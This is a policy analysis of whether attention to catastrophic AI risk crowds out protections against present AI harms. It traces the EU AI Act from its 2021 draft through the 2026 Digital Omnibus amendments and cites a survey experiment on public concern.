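# AI bills, hearings and executive orders as evidence on whether catastrophic-risk policy crowds out present-harm policy

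## The crowding-out claim and how legal texts can test it

The crowding-out claim is that attention to catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence leaves people less protected against the harm AI already does. The argument became common in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause on training the largest AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many leading scientists and company heads signed it. Critics, including researchers who had spent years documenting biased and abusive systems, answered that such warnings would distract lawmakers from those systems. Governments have written a good deal of AI law since then, so researchers can now compare the prediction with drafts, final texts and testimony.

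Present harms are the damage AI systems already cause. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or comparable damage from advanced AI, through weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control, with extinction as the extreme case. The crowding-out claim does not depend on which of the two deserves priority. Someone could worry more about extinction and still accept that talk of it has left people with less protection against fraud.

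### What the two kinds of provision look like

The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, contains a clear example of each. Article 5 lists forbidden practices, and in 2026 the EU added two more. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the additions cover AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban on systems that undress people in photographs starts in December 2026, according to the official announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. This is clearly a present-harm provision, because it would be worth having even if AI never improved again.

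The catastrophic-risk example applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". According to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, these companies must evaluate their models' systemic risks, act to reduce them, and report serious incidents and their responses. Caputo says such rules usually target chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks, mass persuasion and disinformation, and loss of control.

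That list includes disinformation, which is already occurring. Some provisions address both catastrophic risks and present harms, and incident reporting is the best example. Through the same reporting channel, a regulator could learn that one model helped an intruder get into a power grid's controls and that another encouraged a user to self-harm. Anyone who sorts provisions into these two categories has to decide where to put incident reporting, and that choice can skew the result.

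### Compute thresholds

Many laws about frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, identify those models by the amount of computation used to train them. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its main threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

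By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a small piece of text) in the training data. Caputo puts the training data of leading models in early 2025 at around 15 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on that much text, would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same text, would need 9 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the European threshold and just under the American one.

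Lawmakers like these thresholds for practical reasons. For some years, more computation in training produced more capable models at a fairly predictable rate, and the chips and electricity involved are scarce enough for a regulator to track. A high threshold also limits the burden to a few rich companies. Caputo focuses mainly on the thresholds' weakness, which is that computation is only a proxy for capability. Developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and this counts as training only if the term is read broadly. The AI Act partly addresses the problem by also letting the European Commission designate a model by decision and by requiring it to keep the criteria up to date.

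In a test of crowding out, a compute threshold is decent evidence that the drafters had frontier models in mind but poor evidence of which harms concerned them, because the duties that apply above the threshold may cover discrimination as well as weapons. A rule against biased hiring software normally applies regardless of how much computation was used to train the software.

### The claim and its mechanism

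Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained in June 2023 of a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that diverted attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, who researches how to audit algorithms, said that the "sci-fi narrative distracts us from those tractable areas" where work could start immediately. A *Nature* editorial that month was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

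These statements differ in strength. A loss of attention might never affect legislation, but *Nature*'s editors made the stronger claim that doomsday talk "hinders effective regulation of the societal harms AI is causing right now", and that effect ought to be visible in the law. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price quotes, in order to criticize, the editors' second argument, that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". If alarm about extinction weakened the case for regulation in general, catastrophic-risk rules would be scarce as well as present-harm rules.

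*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, gives the fullest account of how crowding out might work. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders must choose. Attention is also limited, and it tends to concentrate because people take cues from one another about what to attend to. Extinction attracts an unusual share of it, since any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs every finite harm. They add that rules written with superintelligence in mind may fit present problems badly, and may even get in the way of solving them. For instance, limits on the open release of models might help contain a rogue system but make it harder to keep AI transparent or to prevent monopolies.

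Richards and colleagues conclude that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". They do not want to stop research on existential risk, but they oppose making it a global priority. They also grant that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, and this concession matters more than they allow. Legislators' time is finite, but the share spent on AI is not fixed, so scarcity alone cannot show whether concern about rogue AI takes time from algorithmic discrimination or from an unrelated subject such as farm subsidies. In the second case, AI as a whole would get more time than before.

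Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff were still making the claim throughout 2025, according to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). They argued that the story of an imminent takeover diverts public and regulatory attention from the concentration of economic and computational power. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, again gives limited resources as the reason to deal with more urgent harms first. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp add that crowding out can also happen through funding and staffing. They point to a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risk, which placed an adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.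 The example shows that the fellowship provided access to a senator, but one would have to check the bills to see whether this weakened any provision on present harms.

### The layering view

People who reject the claim usually see AI law as a set of layers. Caputo writes that frontier rules are often "layered atop" narrower rules in areas such as housing and consumer protection, which address present bias, discrimination and exploitation. Sector regulators keep the work they know, and frontier rules cover what only the most capable models can do. Under the AI Act, both layers can apply to the same model. Its provider owes the systemic-risk duties, and the Act's ordinary rules also apply if someone uses the model to decide who gets into a school.

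Price reaches a similar position from risk management. He argues that regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that concentrating on one at the expense of the other would weaken it. He accepts that time and money are finite but thinks this favors a coordinated approach over separate camps. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *TIME* article, Brauner and Chan argued that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction threats.

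Both sides, including Richards and colleagues, expect work on present problems to reduce the distant danger. They disagree about whether rules aimed at catastrophe help people whom AI harms today, or at least do them no damage. The example of incident reporting suggests that some rules can help. But layering describes how laws fit together once they are passed, and a legislature could pass a frontier law that fits well with its sectoral rules even though those rules are less extensive than they would otherwise have been. Where there are no sectoral rules on AI, a frontier law may have little to build on.

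### An experiment on public concern

The best direct evidence on distraction is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The two political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance, which guards against choosing them to suit the data. One group read five news headlines with their opening lines about existential risks, a second about immediate risks, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone constant across groups.

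Participants then rated different outcomes. In the first study they rated how capable AI was of causing them, in the second how likely they were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and in the third all of these.

Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. If people had a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen.

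The exception was in the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to replicate the earlier two, and there the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of immediate harms than of existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

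The experiments therefore give no consistent support to the claim that long-term risks distract people from present ones, though one question remains open. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, far less exposure than years of news coverage. They could also rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, so they did not have to choose between them.

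A legislature has a limited number of committee hours and floor votes, and how it uses them depends on party leaders, lobbyists, staff expertise and the last election as well as on public worry. Voters could remain anxious about deepfakes while the one committee with jurisdiction spends its year on bioweapons. The public could also become distracted from deepfakes while the committee keeps working on them. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the Zurich finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Studying those effects requires looking at what institutions produced.

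### Four outcomes and their traces

Suppose a government has written or drafted provisions on present harms, and catastrophic-risk provisions then appear. Broadly, one of four things can happen to the present-harm provisions.

In a replacement, lawmakers remove, weaken or delay a present-harm provision and put a catastrophic-risk provision in its place. The finite-attention mechanism predicts replacements, and they should be visible in successive drafts of a bill. For example, the same revision might drop a duty to audit for bias and add a duty to test models for weapons knowledge, and sponsors might explain that the bill needed a sharper focus.

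In an addition, drafters introduce catastrophic-risk provisions and keep or expand the existing harm provisions. The layering view predicts this, so the old articles should reappear in the later draft with the same legal force, dates and regulator.

An exchange can look the same as a replacement in the legal text, but in an exchange, someone who wanted the harm protections removed got that in return for the catastrophic-risk rules. For example, a federal law might create frontier rules and in return override state laws on discrimination. The evidence for an exchange is mostly outside the bill, in testimony, letters, paired amendments and negotiators' own accounts. Exchanges belong in a separate category because the pressure comes from opponents of harm rules, and lawmakers may have been paying full attention to what they gave up.

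Unrelated removal covers harm provisions that lawmakers cut for reasons such as cost or ideology. The main evidence for it is the lawmakers' stated reasons and what happened to the catastrophic-risk provisions. If the catastrophic-risk provisions were cut at the same time, or were never in the text, they are unlikely to have crowded out the harm provisions.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, show why one kind of evidence is not enough, since they added a prohibition but delayed other protections. The law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the ban on intimate images was missing from the Commission's proposal of November 2025 and that the Council and the Parliament each added a version. The same law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring or built into regulated products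 as safety components. The rules for the product group now start on 2 August 2028. The digital-rights network EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) finds that the amendments preserved assessments of the effect on fundamental rights but weakened or complicated the oversight powers of rights bodies. The official reason for the changes was to simplify and streamline.

Changes in binding force need the same care, because a duty moved from an enforceable article into a voluntary code loses most of its strength even if the wording stays the same. Stated reasons are the weakest evidence among these materials, since a legislator who traded a protection away has a strong motive to blame the budget.

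### Share and level

Counts across hundreds of AI policy documents exist, but whether they can settle the crowding-out claim depends largely on what they count. If a bill contains only ten present-harm provisions and a committee adds five on catastrophic risk, the share of present-harm provisions falls from 100% to 67%, even though nobody has lost any protection.

If the committee also postpones two of the ten harm provisions, the text still has ten and the share is still 67%, but only eight apply on the day the law takes effect. This time people lose some protection at first, and the share does not reflect the loss. The table compares these versions with two others.

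| Version of the bill | Harm provisions | Catastrophic-risk provisions | Harm share of text | Harm provisions in force on day one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| Five catastrophic-risk provisions added | 10 | 5 | 67% | 10 |
| Same, with two harm provisions delayed | 10 | 5 | 67% | 8 |
| Five catastrophic-risk and two harm provisions added | 12 | 5 | 71% | 12 |
| Two harm provisions cut, nothing added | 8 | 0 | 100% | 8 |

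The bottom row has a perfect share but less protection than the original. Crowding out is a claim about the level of protection, and a share is at most a hint about where attention went.

The level can also reflect delays. A law with ten harm provisions in force from the start provides 50 provision-years of protection over its first five years. If two of them start two years late, the total falls to 46, a loss of 8%. This count still gives a ban with heavy fines the same weight as a duty to publish a leaflet, so researchers also need to read the provisions.

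### The missing counterfactual

Crowding out is a causal claim, so reading legal texts cannot fully settle it. The effect of catastrophic-risk attention on harm protection is the difference between the protection people have and the protection they would have had without that attention. Archives record only the first. They do not show a harm bill that was never written because the staff member who might have drafted it was working on bioweapons policy.

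The bill that kept its ten harm provisions and gained five others counts as an addition under the definitions above, but the documents would be the same whether the new topic had limited the number of harm provisions or made them possible. Perhaps harm law was growing quickly at the time, and the committee would have written fourteen harm provisions without the new topic. In that case four were crowded out, even though none were removed from the bill. Or perhaps AI got onto the agenda only because of alarm about catastrophe, and without it the bill would have died in committee, along with all ten harm provisions.

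Legal texts are therefore better for detecting crowding out than for ruling it out. If the record shows lawmakers replacing a present-harm measure with a catastrophic-risk one and giving their reasons, that is strong evidence for the claim. If lawmakers repeatedly add catastrophic-risk measures without removing present-harm ones, the claim becomes less likely. Such a pattern weakens confident versions of the claim, such as the one in *Nature*, more than a cautious version about bills that might otherwise have existed.

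Some evidence can help estimate what would have happened to present-harm policy if lawmakers had not taken up catastrophic risk. Earlier drafts of a bill show what lawmakers intended before they turned to catastrophic risk. Records may explain why a present-harm bill stalled, and if a committee chairman said there was no time for it, researchers can check how the committee spent its time. Places that never took up catastrophic risk offer another comparison, though they differ in many other ways.

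Periods when catastrophic risk falls out of favor can also help test the claim. The Brookings commentary observes that policymakers at the 2025 AI summit in Paris moved away from existential risk after two years of emphasis on safety. If the two concerns compete for a fixed amount of attention, protections against present harms should have gained from such a retreat. But a government may lose interest in catastrophic risk because it has lost interest in regulating AI at all. Both kinds of rule would then shrink together, whether or not one had been crowding out the other.

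## The EU AI Act from the 2021 draft to the 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act is a good first case because its first draft predates the public alarm about extinction. The Commission, the EU's executive, published that draft in April 2021. The Council, where ministers from the member governments sit, and the elected Parliament then each adopted their own version, and the institutions negotiated a final text in late 2023. Readers can usually tell from these four texts who wanted a change and whether they wanted it before catastrophic risk was on the agenda.

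### The Commission's draft, 2021

The European Commission proposed to regulate uses of AI and wrote no rules for the underlying models. Article 5 of its draft banned four practices. Two were forms of manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm, either through subliminal techniques or by exploiting a group's age or disability. The third was social scoring by public authorities, in which the state rates people's trustworthiness and treats them unfairly because of the score. The fourth was police use of live biometric identification, mainly facial recognition, in public places. This ban had large exceptions. Police could still use the technology to look for victims, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and find suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

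High-risk systems were the tier below the bans. Some were safety components of products, such as medical devices, that already needed an outside inspection. The rest were systems for uses listed in Annex III, which covered biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Any system on the list was automatically high-risk, and its provider had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

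The draft contained 44 definitions, none of them for general-purpose AI. It also did not require fundamental-rights impact assessments. Article 27 of the final Act requires some organizations to carry out this assessment, which examines a high-risk system's likely effects on people's rights, before they use the system. The Commission estimated that enforcing the law at EU level would take ten full-time staff.

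### The Council's version, 2022

A compromise text that the Council of the EU discussed in 2021 extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. The position that the Council adopted on 6 December 2022 also extended the ban on exploiting vulnerable people to cover those who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation.

Ministers cut back other parts of the draft. The Council of the EU (2022) announced a "horizontal layer" on top of Annex III, which would exempt a listed system from the high-risk rules if it was unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. The Council described its revised requirements for the remaining systems as "less burdensome". Ministers also deleted three uses from the annex (police detection of deepfakes, crime analytics and checks on travel documents) and added two (critical digital infrastructure,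 and life and health insurance).

This version came six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than three months before the open letter calling for a pause on large training runs. Fear of advanced AI can therefore hardly explain its filter on Annex III, which is arguably the most important narrowing in the Act's history because it lets a provider conclude that its own product falls outside the rules.

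Ministers added general-purpose AI to the Act in the same text. They had in mind a system that one company builds and another puts into a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool. They wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to the company that built the system, and they left the details to an implementing act, a rule that the Commission would write later. The earliest provisions on general-purpose AI therefore extended the rules on present harms.

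### Parliament's version, 2023

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The Center for AI Safety had published its sentence on extinction two weeks before. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists nine kinds of banned practice. Among the new ones were:

- predictive policing based on profiling, location or past offenses
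- emotion recognition by police and border guards, at work and in schools
- scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- sorting people by sensitive traits, such as ethnic origin or political views, on the basis of biometric data

Members also removed the exceptions for live facial recognition and restricted its use on recorded footage.

They also extended the high-risk list to systems meant to influence elections, software that monitors students during exams, and the recommendation systems of major social media platforms. This version was the first to require a fundamental-rights impact assessment from almost anyone who put a high-risk system to use.

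Parliament wanted model developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative systems would also have had to disclose AI-made content, guard against illegal output and summarize the copyrighted material in their training data. Parliament did not propose a separate class for the most dangerous models.

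This vote is some evidence against the crowding-out claim, but it does not prove that the extinction statement distracted nobody, because Parliament's committees had settled most of the text by 11 May, before the statement appeared. But the pause letter was seven weeks old by then, and members did not cut back the bans in response to either document.

### The final text

In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement on extinction risk from AI in her annual address to Parliament. Negotiators moved toward two tiers of rules for AI models, with heavier duties for the most capable. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct for model developers instead. They worried that European companies would fall behind, and their objection did not involve the harm provisions.

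The three governments lost most of that argument. The final Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has binding rules for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55 of Chapter V. Articles 51 and 52 set out how a model is classed as carrying systemic risk, with training computation as one criterion, and require its developer to notify the Commission. Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation, simulated attacks, incident reporting and security measures.

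The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) lists the main changes from the Commission's draft, starting with the rules for AI models. The short list also includes additional bans and "better protection of rights" through the impact assessment.

Article 5 had grown from four bans to eight. Parliament proposed all four additions, but some were narrowed before the final text. The ban on emotion recognition applies only at work and in schools, so police and border guards may still use it. The ban on predictive policing covers only predictions about an individual that rest solely on profiling or personality traits, so forecasts based on location remain legal. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that some member states had asked for the exemptions, and that the Council had secured permission to use live facial recognition in cases such as terrorist threats and searches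 for victims. The 2021 draft already allowed it in much the same cases.

Elections and insurance stayed on the high-risk list, but social media recommendations were removed. The impact assessment also stayed in, and the European Parliament said its members had "successfully managed" to include it. But Article 27 now requires the assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do one.

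| Text | Bans (Article 5) | High-risk list (Annex III) | Rights impact assessment | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Four | Eight areas, automatic | None | No rules |
| Council, December 2022 | Four, two of them wider | Three uses deleted, two added, filter introduced | None | Some high-risk requirements, details left for later |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Nine, no exceptions for live facial recognition | Longer, with elections and social media | Nearly all users of high-risk systems | Duties for all developers |
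| Regulation 2024/1689 | Eight, with police exceptions | Longer than in 2021, with filter | Public services, credit, insurance | Basic duties for all, heavier duties for systemic risk |
| Regulation 2026/1744 | Ten | Same areas, later start | Kept, with less paperwork | Same duties, same dates |

The negotiation that produced the rules on systemic risk also expanded the list of incidents that companies must report, which made incident reporting a better tool against discrimination. The 2021 draft defined a "serious incident" as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The final definition adds breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

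Parliament may have made concessions on policing partly to get the model chapter. Negotiators settled both subjects within a few days in December 2023, and France wanted weaker rules on both. But governments had defended the policing exceptions since 2021, when there was no model chapter to trade, and Parliament's complete ban had never been law. Compared with the Commission's draft, the Act bans more, lists more high-risk uses and adds an impact assessment. The main loss is the filter, which ministers wrote in 2022. The model chapter therefore counts as an addition to present-harm policy. South Korea later passed a statute with a similar two-part structure.

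### What counts as a systemic risk

The layers of the layering view overlap in EU law, because systemic risk covers some present harms as well.

Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

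Since fundamental rights are part of the definition, discrimination can in principle qualify. The European Union's *Recital 110* makes this explicit. (A recital explains the purpose of a law and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties of its own.) It begins with major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, and in the same sentence reaches "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It then turns to dangers that "international approaches" have identified, which one can count as eight. Six of them are the usual material of catastrophic-risk warnings:

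- deliberate misuse and loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- models that control physical systems or interfere with infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- chain reactions that could affect an entire city

The other two are harmful bias and discrimination, and disinformation together with damage to privacy.

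Bias fits the recital more easily than it fits the definition. A small or old hiring filter can reject women as reliably as a frontier model can, so a developer's lawyer could argue that bias is not "specific" to high-impact capabilities and falls outside Article 55. A regulator could answer that when thousands of employers rely on one model, its bias affects applicants everywhere, and that only a very capable model gets adopted so widely. Both readings are reasonable, and developers need to know which one prevails so they can decide what to test for.

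### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The code sets out one way for developers to comply with Articles 53 and 55. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show compliance by other means.

The Code has three chapters. The ones on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security, by far the longest, is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. Signatories to it must always assess four risks:

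- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattack
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and an appendix lists non-discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse material among its examples. But each company judges for itself whether its model poses these risks. If it considers discrimination and concludes that the model poses no systemic risk of that kind, it can skip the full assessment, which is mandatory for biological weapons.

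Earlier drafts, from late 2024, would have required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination, among other risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission, but discrimination stayed on the additional list.

The demotion of bias is the closest thing to crowding out in the EU record. Catastrophic risks did not replace it, because weapons, cyberattack and loss of control were already on the mandatory list and the drafters added nothing new. There are also other explanations. Developers had lobbied for lighter commitments throughout, and the word "specific" in the definition gave the drafters a legal reason to drop bias. Even so, when the drafters shortened the list, they kept the risks associated with catastrophe and demoted the one that critics of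 catastrophic-risk warnings care about most. This is roughly what one would expect from Richards and colleagues' account of scarce attention.

How much the change harmed people depended on the rest of the Act. Hiring, credit and policing systems would still have to meet the high-risk requirements whatever model they used, and these were due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2026.

### The Digital Omnibus

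They did not start then, because the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) amended the Act first. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025. According to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* (2026), Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

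Article 113 of the AI Act sets most of the starting dates. The table compares the original version, the European Union's *Article 113* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), with the amended version, the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. It also includes two transitional dates from Article 111.

| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
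| Duties of model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
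| Bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The official text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the start date of the rules for general-purpose models unchanged. It rewrites points (a) and (c) in the third paragraph of Article 113 and adds a point (d), but it does not amend point (b), under which the chapter on these models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a consolidated copy of the law, shows that the deadline for older models is also unchanged.

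Enforcement began as planned on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents from model developers, obtain access to models for testing and order developers to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

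The Omnibus removed one power from the model rules. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act, which would give the code general validity across the EU. Instead, it publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

### What the delay costs

The delay for Annex III is 16 months, so in the five years from August 2026 the rules will apply for 44 months instead of 60, or 27% less time.

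That figure is too low because, under Article 111, a high-risk system that reached the market before the starting date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Moving the date therefore extends this exemption to every system launched in the meantime. For example, a company that launches a tool for screening job applicants in October 2026 would have had to comply from the first day under the old timetable, but can now keep selling it to private employers after December 2027 without ever complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirm that the exemption covers new units of the same type and model. Software changes often, so many products will lose the exemption within a few years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

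Model developers have no equivalent to the exemption for unchanged high-risk systems. They get two extra years to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This difference is weak evidence of favoritism toward frontier rules, because the exemption was already in the Commission's 2021 draft. The Omnibus enlarged the exemption's effect.

The Omnibus made smaller changes to other harm provisions. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the Commission proposed ending registration for systems whose providers use the filter to declare them not high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but reduced the information providers must submit, so outsiders can still see who has claimed the exemption. Organizations that must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights may now reuse parts of their data protection assessment.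 Machinery is now regulated under its own sectoral law instead of directly under the Act, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law by August 2028. The Omnibus also lets developers and users of AI systems outside the high-risk class process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

The two bans are a real gain. The one on intimate material covers video and audio as well as images. A provider breaks either ban if it sells a system for making the forbidden material, or if its system lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without significant technical modification. This second test matters more because it covers general image generators as well as dedicated "nudification" apps. Users are liable only if they use a system in order to make such material. In an April 2026 note to member governments,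 the Council of the EU (2026) reported that negotiators had agreed to frame the bans narrowly to avoid covering harmless systems. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum under the model chapter.

### Whether the delay was a replacement

The Omnibus delayed present-harm provisions but did not replace them with catastrophic-risk provisions. Its only new prohibitions concern present harms.

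Even so, by August 2026 the EU was enforcing its rules on the most capable models, while its main rules on hiring, credit, schools and policing would not apply for more than another year. Crowding out would produce this pattern, so the reasons for the delay deserve scrutiny.

The recitals give the official reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. Three things were late: the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance, official guidance, and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. According to the recitals, starting in August 2026 would have raised costs and put effective application at risk. The facts support much of this. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and they missed their deadline. Many governments were also late in naming authorities, and neither delay was caused by work on catastrophic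 risks such as biological weapons.

The Commission's own delay is harder to dismiss as evidence of crowding out. It was due to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and it missed that date. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had spent much of the previous two years on the Code of Practice. The Code was about two months late, but the rules for those models still started on time. Officials working on the Code might otherwise have finished the guidelines. In that case the Code would have crowded out the guidelines by taking up staff time, and the legal texts cannot rule that out. But prompt guidelines would not have produced the missing standards, so I doubt they would have kept the high-risk rules on schedule.

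The second reason for the delay is cost. The recitals cite competitiveness and innovation, and Marilena Raouna, a minister of Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, praised the deal for "reducing recurring administrative costs". The Omnibus was the seventh in a series of simplification packages, and earlier ones had cut rules on subjects such as sustainability reporting and farming. Since the same campaign loosened rules on both farming and hiring software, the delay was probably mostly unrelated to concern about superintelligence.

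In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French model developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the model rules. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a pause for the high-risk rules only. Practical differences between the two sets of rules are enough to explain this choice. By then the model duties had already started, and a finished Code explained how to meet them. They also applied to a small number of large developers, while the high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of companies in every member state. A belief that frontier models were the more urgent danger may also have contributed.

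Civil society groups warned that weaker protections would lead to severe abuses of human and labor rights and strengthen the big American AI companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps*. The article also describes relentless pressure from the Trump administration and a huge lobbying effort by large technology firms. The critics objected to deregulation and corporate influence, not to distraction by talk of catastrophic risk. If American pressure had decided the matter, we would also expect relief in the chapter on AI models, where American developers carry much of the burden.

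The Commission answered that it was simplifying compliance while keeping the Act's protections. The final recitals likewise describe the changes as made "without reducing the level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights". The law firm Loyens & Loeff also writes that the extensions leave the substance of the risk-based framework unchanged. This is a fair description of most of the requirements, but they would not protect a job applicant whom an exempt system rejects in 2028.

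The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a much larger role in policing present harms. It now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, including the best-known chatbots, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Office developed around general-purpose models, but it will now enforce the ban on sexual deepfakes against some of the biggest companies. The regulation requires "adequate resources" for this but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. If the Office runs short of staff, its managers will have to choose between checking a developer's bioweapons tests and pursuing a complaint about a nudification tool, and the Act sets no order of priority.

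## Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

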